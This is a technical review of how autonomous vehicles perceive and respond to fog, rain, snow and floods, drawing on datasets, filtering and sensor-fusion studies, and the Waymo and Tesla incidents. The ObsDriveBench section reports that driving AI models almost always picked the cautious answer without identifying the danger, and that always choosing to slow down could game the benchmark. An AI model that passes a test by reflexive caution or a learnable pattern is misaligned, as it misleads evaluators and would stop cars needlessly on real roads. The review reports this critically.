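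| RADIATE | Rotating radar, lidar, stereo camera | About 3 hours | 2D boxes on radar images | Fog, rain and snow, by name |
| ACDC | Camera | About 4,000 images | A class for every pixel | Fog, rain, snow and night, by name |
| K-Radar | Camera, lidar, radar that also measures height | About 35,000 frames in 58 sequences | 3D boxes | Fog, rain, sleet, light and heavy snow, by name |
| WADS-3D | 64-channel lidar | 4,100 frames from 2,050 scans | 30,104 boxes, cars only | Snow, with flakes making up 0.7 to 28% of lidar points |
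| Snowy Scenes | 128-channel lidar, colour and thermal cameras | Over 22,000 samples, with labels on over 5,000 scans | 221,000 3D boxes and a class for every point, flakes included | Snow |
| Fog-FWL | Lidar that stores the whole returning signal | 7,527 real and 12,000 simulated frames | 3D boxes and labels on the signal | Artificial fog, graded by how much it weakens the signal |

These datasets are less varied than their frame counts suggest. Aksoy reports that Snowy Scenes was recorded over a total of 14.4 km, so many of its scans show the same streets a moment apart.

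Severity is even harder to compare. A label such as "heavy snow" does not correspond to a fixed snowfall rate, and the share of lidar points that come from snowflakes depends on the lidar as well as the snowfall. That share averages 9.0% in WADS-3D and 6.7% in CADC, but the WADS-3D lidar has twice as many channels. An engineer with an operational design domain (ODD) limit in mm/h or metres of visibility cannot look up a matching score in either dataset.

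### The same model in clear and adverse weather

The table compares scores for models that researchers tested in both kinds of weather without changing the model in between.

| Test | Sensors | Clear or normal | Adverse | AP in clear | AP in adverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADC+ | Lidar | Real, clear | Real snow | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Adver-City-R | Lidar and camera | Simulated, clear | Simulated rain, 40 mm/h | 67.4 | 65.3 |
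| Adver-City-R | Lidar and camera | Simulated, clear | Simulated fog | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| K-Radar | Lidar and radar | Real, normal | Real heavy snow | 76.8 | 53.8 |
| K-Radar | Lidar and radar | Real, normal | Real fog | 76.8 | 89.7 |
| MAN TruckScenes | Lidar | Real, clear or overcast | Real fog | 17.7 | 25.8 |

CADC+ gives the best estimate of the loss in real snow, because Tang and colleagues tried to keep everything but the weather the same. They searched more than 400 clear-weather drives by the same test car for ones that matched each snowy drive in road, direction and lane. Some pairs are only a day apart. For 21 of the 74 snowy drives they found no close match and substituted similar places, such as another car park. Even so, the snowy and clear halves have almost the same number of lidar points per object and objects per frame. A detector trained on the clear drives lost about 9 of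 its 73.5 AP in the snow.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* uses simulation to replay the same traffic in different weather. The CARLA simulator applies weather to camera images but not to lidar, so the paper uses a separate physical model to weaken the lidar signal and add false points. Rain at 40 mm/h, which is heavy in PAS 1883:2020 and very heavy in the Open Simulation Interface, lowered the lidar-camera system's score by only 2 AP, while fog halved it. The paper gives rain rates but no visibility for the fog, so the fog result does not show at what visibility a real system would lose half its score.

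In the two results from real fog, both lidar-based systems surprisingly did better in fog than without it. For MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from lorries, *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* explains that all the fog recordings come from motorways, where fewer objects block each other from view. The clear recordings also include cities, so the comparison mainly measures how much easier motorways are. K-Radar has the same weakness because its fog and normal-weather recordings come from different drives. Its loss of 23 AP in heavy snow may also be partly due to differences between the streets.

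A 2024 study cited by Yang and Bos has a similar problem. It found vehicle detection up to 50% worse in heavy snow, but it pooled four datasets with different lidars, so some of the loss may come from the change of sensor. Mahin and colleagues found a large night-time loss for cameras, but the dataset changed along with the weather and light.

### Why detection can improve in heavier snow

Yang and Bos tried to isolate the effect of snowfall by sorting the frames within each dataset by the number of snowflakes in the lidar scan. They tested five detectors of different designs, and all five scored higher as the snowfall became heavier in both WADS-3D and CADC.

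Removing the flakes from the scans with a filter did not change this trend, so the flakes were not what helped. Nor were the cars closer in heavy snow. The best statistical explanation was the number of lidar points on each car, which rose with snowfall (the correlation was 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC). Yang and Bos suggest several causes:

- Clean car paint acts partly like a mirror and can deflect a laser pulse away from the lidar, while a coat of snow scatters some of the light back.
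- A layer of snow makes the car larger.
- The lidar may record flakes just in front of a car as part of its surface.
- Snow covers bushes and kerbs, which makes the background simpler.

A separate study by the same researchers, which used four lidars to compare clean and snow-covered vehicles, supports the first two causes. The third is hard to exclude with a filter that removes isolated points, because a snowflake close to a car has many neighbouring points.

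The finding applies only to cars, and mostly to cars that have stood in the snow long enough to collect some. Pedestrians collect much less, and Yang and Bos have not yet tested whether snow makes them easier or harder to detect. Their work also reveals a gap in most simulated snow, which puts flakes in the air but no snow on objects. In these simulations, detection only gets worse as snowfall increases.

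### Missing signals and misread ones

A detector can miss a car because too little light came back from it, or because the returns look unlike anything in its training data. Better training can fix only the second problem, because no model can detect a car that returns no signal to any sensor.

CADC+ gives a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. When Tang and colleagues trained the detector on snowy drives instead of clear ones, its AP in snow rose from 64.2 to 67.4. This recovered about a third of the original loss, and that third was probably due to distribution shift. The other two thirds may be due to signal that snow removed or buried in noise, although more snowy training data might recover more. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow acts both as noise and as a different kind of data.

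Some test methods exclude objects that the sensors missed completely. The MAN TruckScenes test scores a car only if at least one lidar or radar point hit it. A car that fog hid from both sensors therefore does not count as a miss, and the score stays high when the sensors are at their worst. People who label lidar scans by eye may unintentionally omit such cars too.

### Models that reason about what they cannot observe

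*ObsDriveBench*, from July 2026, tests whether models that combine vision and language can reason, as a driver in fog does, that a road that looks empty may not be. It has about 13,000 multiple-choice test questions on 1,300 moments from K-Radar. The model receives the camera image, and the lidar and radar data drawn as maps seen from above. The questions cover how well each sensor can observe an object, where things are, and what is risky.

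| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alpamayo 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well can this sensor observe the object? | 43.6% | 54.5% | 12.2% |
| Which sensor observes it best? | 19.4% | 27.7% | 8.2% |
| Do the sensors agree? | 59.4% | 82.4% | 26.5% |
| Which object in the map is this one in the image? | 62.0% | 89.1% | 7.6% |
| Where is the risk? | 53.3% | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| What is the safe fallback? | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
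| Is this path safe? | 54.5% | 72.3% | 42.5% |

The models nearly always chose a cautious action but often could not identify the danger, so their high fallback scores are weak evidence of understanding. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, got 99.6% of the fallback questions right but matched fewer than one object in twelve between the camera image and the map. A model could probably do well on these questions by always choosing to slow down, but on the road this would make the car stop unnecessarily whenever there was mist.

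The low scores on sensor questions may also arise because general vision models have seen few lidar or radar maps and misread them, rather than because they reason badly about visibility. Adding the two maps to the camera image raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores by 4.5 percentage points on spatial questions and 1.6 on risk questions. Two models built for driving gained even less.

The figures in *ObsDriveBench* do not consistently support its claim that models do worse in bad weather. When asked how well a sensor can observe an object, GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in fog. One row of the weather results is almost certainly a copying error, since two models with very different overall scores have identical figures in all five kinds of weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped write the labels and questions before people checked them, which may have given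 it an advantage.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL on similar questions, first in normal weather and then in bad weather, and called the result ObsDrive. Training raised the model's score from 43.7% to 65.3% on the sensor questions and from 52.2% to 99.0% on whether a path is safe. The jump on path safety suggests that the safe and unsafe paths in the benchmark follow a pattern that a model can learn. On another benchmark, DriveBench, which adds artificial weather to camera images, ObsDrive beat the original model by only 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. It did slightly worse than the original on real rainy scenes from a third dataset, using only the camera.

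### Filtering false lidar points

The simplest filter deletes isolated lidar points, which it finds by counting neighbours within a fixed radius. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*, point out that this filter may delete a distant car along with the snow. Later filters widen the radius with distance, as Introvigne and colleagues did, or account for the average spacing of the points.

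Learned filters recognise the pattern of flakes or drops, but many need too much memory and time to run on a vehicle's computer. *3D-OutDet* (Raisuddin, Cortinhal and colleagues, 2024) reduces both with a network that processes only each point's nearest neighbours. On WADS, it needs 99.9% less memory and 83% less time per scan, while filtering quality drops by 0.16%.

This filter is probably behind the segmentation figure from ROADVIEW, the European harsh-weather project. According to CCAM, the project's filtering improves segmentation by about 5% and object detection by up to 2%, but CCAM does not name the measures. Segmentation software gives every lidar point a class, such as road, car or building. The usual score is mean IoU. For each class, it divides the number of points that both the software and the annotator put in the class by the number that at least one of them put there, then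 averages the results over the classes. *3D-OutDet* reports that filtering improves mean IoU on WADS by up to 5.08%, and Aksoy, who coordinates ROADVIEW, presents the project's segmentation results on the same dataset. So the 5% is most likely a best case in severe snow.

The origin of the 2% detection figure is less clear. It may come from CADC, since CORDIS illustrates its account of the project with car detection on that dataset. A small gain on CADC would fit the results of Yang and Bos, whose filter raised AP by an average of 6.7 on WADS-3D but made almost no difference on CADC.

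Yang and Bos conclude that detectors can ignore moderate snow without a filter but need one in extreme snow, particularly with a high-resolution lidar. Their comparison does not fully establish this, because they fine-tuned the CADC detectors on half of that dataset, while the WADS-3D detectors had been trained only on clear-weather scans from Germany. Training on snowy streets and the same sensor could explain part of the difference.

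*Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All Weather Autonomy* (2025) finds that filters remove only part of the weather noise and that engineers must tune them to the lidar, the task and the kind of weather. ROADVIEW has a filter that learns without labelled snow, but Raisuddin, Gouigah and Aksoy, in *Supplementary Information*, still set its threshold for WADS by looking at the results of five settings. With the threshold at zero, the filter found no snow, and above the value they chose, it missed more flakes and deleted more real points.

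No filter can recover a car whose return was too weak for the lidar to record. Fog-FWL addresses this problem with a full-waveform lidar, which stores the whole curve of returning light instead of one or a few peaks. Software can then search that curve for a car's weak echo behind the fog's strong one. This method produces far more data per pulse. Fog-FWL has not yet reported detection results, and all its real recordings were made in artificial fog.

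### Training on real or simulated weather

Training on snow lowers detection scores in clear weather. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the snow-trained detector gained 3.2 AP in snow but lost 4.4 on clear drives, with about the same number of labels. When the team used equal shares of snowy and clear data, plus automatic labels for the frames in between, the detector came close to its best score in both conditions. Even on the snowy drives, scores peaked when about three quarters of the training data came from snow.

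Labelling is the main expense because people have to draw the boxes. Tang and colleagues could afford to label only about 30% of their clear frames. They labelled every tenth training frame by hand, trained a detector on those, and used it to label the rest. On the snowy drives, this approach reached an AP of 70.8, slightly above the 70.2 of a detector trained entirely on human labels. A manufacturer could therefore label data from many more winter days on the same budget. However, automatic labels may repeat the first detector's mistakes, so the test data still need complete human labels.

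Simulated weather avoids most of this work. Software adds snowflakes or fog to a clear recording, weakens the lidar returns behind them, and keeps the existing bounding boxes. It can also produce conditions that are too rare or dangerous to record. But the simulation has to match the particular lidar, and Tang and colleagues left simulated snow out of their tests partly because the available methods did not suit their sensor.

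They did test the reverse, making clear data by removing flakes from snowy scans. On real clear drives, a detector trained on the output of the better of two filters scored 68.8, compared with 73.5 for one trained on real clear data and 69.2 for one trained on unfiltered snow. The filters leave some flakes, delete some real points and cannot restore what the snow hid. Artificial clear weather therefore differs from real clear weather as training data, and artificial bad weather probably differs from real bad weather too. A manufacturer can use simulation to add variety to training, but needs real recordings to confirm that the vehicle has improved.

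### Cleaning and shielding sensors

When the obstruction is on the sensor, cleaning it may recover more than any change to the software. Sabry and colleagues tested an air jet in the rain, and it raised their pedestrian detection rate fivefold. They used one camera, a compact detector and only 100 seconds of recording per condition, so the exact gain may not carry over to other cars. Even with the jet, the detector missed pedestrians in more than half of the frames, which makes it hard to track where a person is going.

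The jet needs a blower that moves up to 12 cubic metres of air a minute and runs on mains voltage from the car's inverter. One blower can serve several cameras through branching tubes. As an alternative, Sabry and colleagues mention an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes drops off the lens, but it costs over 100 euros and serves only one camera. Water-repellent sprays wear off, and heated housings from the film industry can cost several thousand euros each.

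A shield keeps dirt off the sensor but then needs cleaning itself. Aksoy shows wet snow building up on a flat shield in front of ROADVIEW's sensors at moderate speed. Neither cleaning nor shielding helps with fog or spray in the air ahead.

### Combining sensors

Combining sensors can recover objects that one of them misses, provided the software knows which sensor to trust. *RAF* tests this with two existing detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, that use lidar and radar. The team added a camera to each in two ways. In the simpler version, the network learned to use all three sensors from the detection task alone. The other version also learned to judge how reliable each part of the camera image is:

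1. People sort the recordings by whether the camera image is clear, partly blocked or fully blocked.
2. The network compares the camera's features at each spot with those from lidar and radar. It learns to score the match high in clear images and low in blocked ones.
3. These scores train a small extra network that estimates reliability, *r*, from the image alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. During driving, the software multiplies each camera feature by 0.2 + 0.8*r*. A completely unreliable part of the image keeps a fifth of its strength.

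The table gives AP from above for three states of the camera image on K-Radar.

| Detector | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added simply | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera with reliability estimate | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added simply | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
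| 3D-LRF, camera with reliability estimate | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

A blocked camera lowered the score substantially when the network had not been trained to recognise the blockage, and 3D-LRF lost a third of its score. With the reliability estimate, the camera improved the score when it had at least a partial view and barely lowered it when blocked. Even the versions without a camera scored much lower in the last column, so lidar and radar were weaker there too. The method does not yet estimate the reliability of those two sensors.

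Adding the camera to L4DR also doubled the calculations per frame and cut the processing speed from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. At 100 km/h, the car would travel 6.6 metres between frames instead of 5.2. A production system would need faster hardware or a smaller network.

In the simulated fog of *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, the best radar-camera system scored 65.1, while the lidar-camera system scored 33.0. The radar-camera system had scored about the same in clear weather, 64.8, but the team deliberately left the simulated radar undegraded in fog. The test therefore measures how much radar unaffected by fog would help when lidar fails, and cannot measure how much performance radar itself would lose.

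The same team also tested on real recordings of foggy motorways from MAN TruckScenes, where simply adding radar to lidar lowered AP from 25.8 to 24.5. AP rose to 33.8 after the team used the radar's speed measurements to direct the network's attention to moving objects and combined several successive radar scans. These changes added only 3 milliseconds per frame. The gain is encouraging, but the whole experiment used about 3,960 frames, only a tenth of them for testing.

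### Sharing data between vehicles

A connected vehicle can also use what other vehicles detect. This helps most when a lorry or a building blocks its view, because another vehicle may have a view from the far side. In fog, a car closer to a hazard can report it before the cars behind could detect it.

Sharing data between vehicles does not help much if they all have the same weakness. In the simulated tests, up to five vehicles within 70 metres of one another exchanged data, but the AP of the lidar-only system still fell from 69.5 in clear weather to 36.0 in fog. The AP of the version with radar and speed-guided attention fell from 74.8 to 64.9. All the simulated systems shared data, so these figures compare sensors and do not measure how much sharing contributed.

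The data also have to be positioned accurately and arrive on time. If a sender misjudges its own heading by 0.6°, a car 70 metres from it appears about 0.7 metres to one side. For a car 2 metres wide, that alone reduces the IoU to below 0.5. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a car travelling at 100 km/h appears 5.6 metres behind its true position, more than its own length, unless the receiver corrects for the car's motion. The lidar-radar system performed best when data arrived instantly, but the radar-camera system outperformed it at delays of 200 milliseconds or more.

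As with road reports, the first vehicles will have few others to share data with and must drive safely without them. Roadside sensors can fill in at dangerous junctions, as ROADVIEW has demonstrated, but they need funding and cleaning.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla rejects most of this hardware. It stopped fitting radar to its main North American models in 2021 and does not use lidar in its production cars. Over the years, its chief executive, Elon Musk, has made three main arguments for this. He says that people drive by sight, so cameras and a good enough network should be able to do the same, and that lidar adds cost without a matching benefit. He also argues that extra sensors make the car less safe, because when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose between them.

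The third reason has some experimental support. Adding radar to lidar made detection slightly worse on MAN TruckScenes, and adding a blocked camera made it much worse on K-Radar. Extra sensors clearly don't help until the software can weight them by reliability. But the camera caused the conflict in the K-Radar tests, and a camera-only car would have had no useful image. The reliability estimate also removed nearly all of the harm, so the conflict looks like a solvable engineering problem.

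Human sight is a weaker standard of comparison in bad weather than in clear air, because people also drive badly in fog, as the high death rate in US low-visibility crashes suggests. A camera may detect more contrast than an eye, but bad weather can still stop light from reaching it.

Those who favour combining sensors argue that sensors using light and sensors using radio waves seldom fail together. In *RAF*, a camera and radar detector called CRN scored 41.5 on K-Radar across all weather, and adding lidar raised the score to 66.4. In heavy snow, the gain was smaller, from 40.4 to 49.1. These figures probably overstate the benefit of lidar, because the team discarded the radar's height measurements to fit CRN's input format.

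These comparisons also do not settle the argument about Tesla, because none of them includes a camera-only detector or Tesla's own networks. *RAF* shrinks its camera images to 320 by 640 pixels and trains on about 17,500 frames, far fewer than a manufacturer can collect from its customers' cars. A detector also needs exact three-dimensional positions to score well on AP, and a camera must estimate these, whereas lidar measures them. Braking often requires less precision, though, and a car can often stop in time even if it places the vehicle ahead a metre too far away.

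Cost matters more for a private car than for a robotaxi, which can spread the price of a lidar over many paid trips. The level of automation matters as well. With driver assistance, a supervising human can take over when the cameras fail, though fog may also block that person's view. An automated driving system (ADS) has no such backup. If it must keep driving in dense fog or spray, the evidence favours at least one sensor that does not depend on light. An ADS that is allowed to slow down or stop could manage with cameras alone, but only if it detects early enough that its view is failing, and it would be out of service more often.

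## How a vehicle acts on what it knows of the weather

A vehicle that has recognised fog, ice or a failing camera still has to decide what to do about it. The first part of that decision falls to the ODD monitor, the function that checks whether current conditions are still inside the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a motorway system may drive only where the optical range is at least 100 metres, and its visibility estimate is 120 metres, give or take 30. A cautious monitor works as follows:

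1. It checks the age of the estimate and discards it if it is too old.
2. It takes the unfavourable end of the range, here 90 metres.
3. It compares 90 with the limit of 100 and treats the vehicle as outside its ODD, although the best single estimate lies inside.
4. It passes the result to the planner, which chooses an action.

If the estimate is missing, the monitor has to treat the limit as broken. With a single threshold of 100 metres, the monitor's result changes every few seconds in patchy fog where visibility hovers around that distance. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, the vehicle might leave its ODD when visibility falls below 100 metres and return only after a minute above 150 metres, although it would lose some driving time in acceptable weather.

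The planner needs to receive reports of sensor degradation separately from reports of the weather, because slush on a lidar window can cut the lidar's range to 45 metres even when the weather is within every ODD limit.

The planner has five main options:

| Action | When it suits | What it requires | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Conditions are inside the ODD with a margin | Fresh estimates | The estimates are wrong |
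| Slow down | The view is short or the road slippery | Estimates of detection distance and grip | Faster traffic behind |
| Reroute | The hazard is in a known place | Early warning and a passable alternative | The alternative is just as bad |
| Hand over to a driver | The car has a person ready to drive | Several seconds of safe driving after the prompt | The person cannot see either |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The vehicle cannot safely continue | Enough perception to find a safe place to stop | The stopped vehicle becomes an obstacle |

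A car travelling at 100 km/h that receives a warning of a fog bank 2 km ahead has 72 seconds to choose among these options. If the car does not detect the fog until it reaches the edge of the bank, it can only brake.

### Speed and visible distance

To avoid a stationary object, a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance *d* at which it reliably detects that object:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*) ≤ *d*

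The first term is the distance covered during the response time *t*, from the moment the object becomes detectable until the brakes take hold. The second is the braking distance for speed *v* and friction coefficient *μ*. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

*v* = *μg* × (√(*t*² + 2*d*/(*μg*)) − *t*)

If a car detects an obstacle 50 metres away, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes with a friction coefficient of 0.5, typical of wet asphalt, it can stop in time from a speed of up to 19.8 m/s, or about 71 km/h. It travels 10 metres before the brakes take hold and 40 metres while braking. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2, the maximum speed falls to 47 km/h.

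The table gives the limits in km/h, rounded down, for the same response time.

| Detection distance | Dry, *μ* = 0.8 | Wet, *μ* = 0.5 | Packed snow, *μ* = 0.2 | Ice, *μ* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | 58 | 48 | 32 | 23 |
| 50 m | 87 | 71 | 47 | 33 |
| 100 m | 129 | 104 | 67 | 48 |

Two extra seconds of response time lower the limit as much as the change from wet asphalt to packed snow. If a human driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice the object, take over and brake, the limit on the wet road at 50 metres is also 47 km/h.

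The formula's inputs are easy to get wrong. The detection distance *d* differs from the optical range, which is the distance at which a camera keeps only 5% of an object's contrast. In fog with an optical range of 50 metres, a detector that needs about a fifth of the contrast to find a pedestrian has a *d* of only 25 metres, so the limit on a wet road is 48 km/h instead of 71. A large, bright lorry may be detectable much farther away than a person in a dark coat, so the planner should use the distance for the least detectable object it has to avoid.

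Uncertain grip has a similar effect. If "snow" covers friction coefficients from 0.15 to 0.35, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 50 metres could be anywhere from 41 to 61 km/h. A planner that takes the middle value, 0.25, will drive at 52 km/h. If the true value is 0.15, the car will reach a pedestrian 50 metres away while still doing about 33 km/h. The planner should therefore use the low end of the range, even though this makes the car slow on most snowy roads. A 5% downhill slope also lowers the limit on packed snow from 47 to 41 km/h.

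The inequality also assumes that the object is standing still and already in the vehicle's path. On a narrow road with an oncoming car, each vehicle can use only about half the distance between them. The inequality does not cover a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

Slowing down can endanger the traffic behind. If an automated car drives at 47 km/h on a foggy motorway and the driver behind is doing 100, the gap between them closes at almost 15 metres a second. A driver who first sees the car at 50 metres has 3.4 seconds to match its speed. A system that knows about the fog early may therefore do better to leave at the last exit before it than to drive through at a speed that is safe only for hazards ahead.

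### Handing over or stopping

With driver assistance, the system mainly has to warn the driver early and clearly. If a Level 3 automated driving system (ADS) gives the person ten seconds to take over at 80 km/h, the car covers 222 metres in that time. A system that detects fog only on entering it must therefore be able to drive more than 200 metres in fog, even though fog is outside its operational design domain (ODD). The declared limit has to be stricter than what the system can actually handle, by at least enough to cover that distance.

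The weather limits of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets the driver look away from the road, are public. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted its use on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any other weather found to impair the system. Standards differ on where heavy rain starts, so the term "heavy rain" alone does not set an exact limit. Drive Pilot was becoming less available by early 2026, when Mercedes-Benz left it out of the revised S-Class.

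A Level 4 vehicle must choose its own stopping place. A car park is better than a hard shoulder, which is better than a live lane, but reaching the better places takes longer and needs working sensors. The choice must also account for the people left inside, because a robotaxi that stops correctly in a dip where water is rising will not stay in a minimal risk condition for long.

Often the safest decision is not to start the trip. In a post about weather, Waymo (2019) recalls a father who reminded his children each winter not to drive on ice. A robotaxi company can suspend service across a whole city at once, and Waymo has done so several times.

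### The Waymo flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo gave this account to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) places the event in San Antonio and reports no injuries. According to The Washington Times (2026), the flood swept the car away.

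The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo automated driving systems. According to Waymo, a vehicle with the defect may slow but not stop when it detects a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The form lists the defect as present in 100% of the recalled systems, which doesn't mean that all of them had driven into water.

Slowing down is the right response to poor visibility or a slippery surface because it shortens the stopping distance, but it does not change the depth of the water. At 40 mph (64 km/h) on wet asphalt, with a half-second response, a car needs about 42 metres to stop, so the vehicle had to decide whether to stop at least that far from the water's edge. Waymo's public report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water or its speed on entering. The software may have detected the flood too late to stop, or it may have had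 plenty of room and judged the water shallow enough to cross. The report's wording, "proceeded at reduced speed", fits the second explanation better.

A compromise is a poor choice here, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the vehicle estimates a probability *p* that the water is impassable, and losing the car to a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. It should then stop whenever *p* is above 0.1%, and the threshold should be even lower with a passenger on board. But a city has thousands of puddles on a rainy day, and a car that cannot judge their depth can seldom put *p* below 0.1%, so it would stop at nearly all of them. A better remedy needs both a more cautious rule and better evidence of depth from maps, gauges or other vehicles.

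As a first remedy, on the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more operating conditions in which a vehicle might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, it could apply these changes everywhere at once. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

This narrowed the ODD but did not change how a vehicle responds to water it has already reached. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the final remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report when the remedy is ready. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on additional software safeguards.

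NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a different Waymo recall, over motorway construction zones, for which the company did deploy a software remedy. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. A similar remedy for flooding would presumably have to improve both how the vehicle recognises deep water and how it decides to stop.

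The interim limits did not keep every vehicle out of water. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during storms on 20 May and got stuck. The next day the company said it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio was already paused. If the Atlanta road was a slow one, the incident fell outside the recall's description, though passengers could be stranded on such a road too. Weather-based limits also depend on the forecast, but flash floods are local and develop quickly, and there is no block-by-block forecast of where a drain will fail.

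### Suspensions in San Francisco

Waymo was already pausing service for floods before the recall. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes a pause on Christmas Day 2025, after a flash flood warning early that morning.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that during the storm of 18 November 2026, water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes near Golden Gate Park. At about 10:20 a Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes that other traffic could still use, and made the jam worse. Several other Waymos had apparently stalled on the same street. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger posted that he had spent an hour and a half on a trip of a few kilometres from North Beach to Mission Bay, and that his car had pulled over about ten times.

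The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports, puts the start of the pause at about 11 a.m. and lists another disabled Waymo at Bayshore Boulevard (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Waymo said that it had followed the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet, which was sensible but evidently not enough. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, also reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

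The car on Oak Street made nearly the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. It stopped at the water, as the recall called for, but it stopped where others needed to pass. This does not show that Waymo had finished its final flood remedy by November, since a car has more room to stop on a slow city street anyway. The incident does show that a stop can protect the vehicle and still cause problems for other traffic, particularly if an ambulance is behind it. Some human drivers did no better that morning, as Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater about 15 minutes later.

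The passenger in the repeatedly stopping car also wrote that he could no longer reach support, and guessed that too many people were calling. A storm makes this likely because it affects every vehicle at once. Suppose 200 cars each need three minutes of help from remote staff once in ten hours of normal driving. On average, one staff member can cover them all. If a flood means each car needs that help every 15 minutes, the fleet requires 40 staff, or 20 if half the cars are withdrawn. A company that plans its remote staff for ordinary days therefore has to withdraw cars well before the streets flood, because a car waiting for help cannot easily drive itself back to its depot.

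Five days later, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service, this time before the next storm arrived, from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. Waymo cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), exceptionally high tides and public safety advice to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, describes the pause as indefinite. It removed the risk of stranded robotaxis but also took away a transport service in a holiday week, even though the storms might have left most streets passable.

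### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name, and it detects the road ahead with cameras alone. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles equipped with FSD.

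On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA alleges that FSD's degradation detection fails to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the system and fails to warn the driver appropriately. It is still investigating this allegation and has not concluded that the defect exists.

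NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the agency's reasons. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency also found further crashes in similar environments from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

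Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It would presumably have made no difference in the other six. Tesla has also spoken publicly of a "direct photon-counting" technique that removes the effect of glare. In March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or in which cars.

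Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, which would also require the distance driven with FSD in fog or glare. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a total for all weather would not provide that distance. Because NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility, its cases also do not show how often FSD warned a driver in time and no crash followed. Gaps in Tesla's data and labels may, however, have led to under-reporting.

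The driver is responsible for supervising FSD and can see fog without a warning, but this is only a partial defence of the system, because the driver cannot see what the software has detected. The display may show a clear lane when the cameras no longer detect the car in front, and glare that ruins a camera image may be merely unpleasant to a driver with sunglasses and a sun visor. To supervise properly, the driver needs some indication when the system has become less reliable.

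Drivers' expectations also matter, because a driver who believes the system can handle heavy snow has less reason to take over in it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to account for public posts, including one stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk stating that it can operate in all conditions. The agency wants to know whether such posts imply that the system is more capable than it is.

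### The intervals that decide whether a warning helps

The request of 2 July asks Tesla to break the sequence from first obscured view to crash into separate times:

| Interval | What happens if it is too long |
| --- | --- |
| From the obscuring condition coming into view to the system recognising it | The car drives on with images it should not trust |
| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | The system knows of the problem but has not chosen a response |
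| From first detection to an alert | The driver does not know that the system is impaired |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash | The driver may have forgotten or dismissed the warning |

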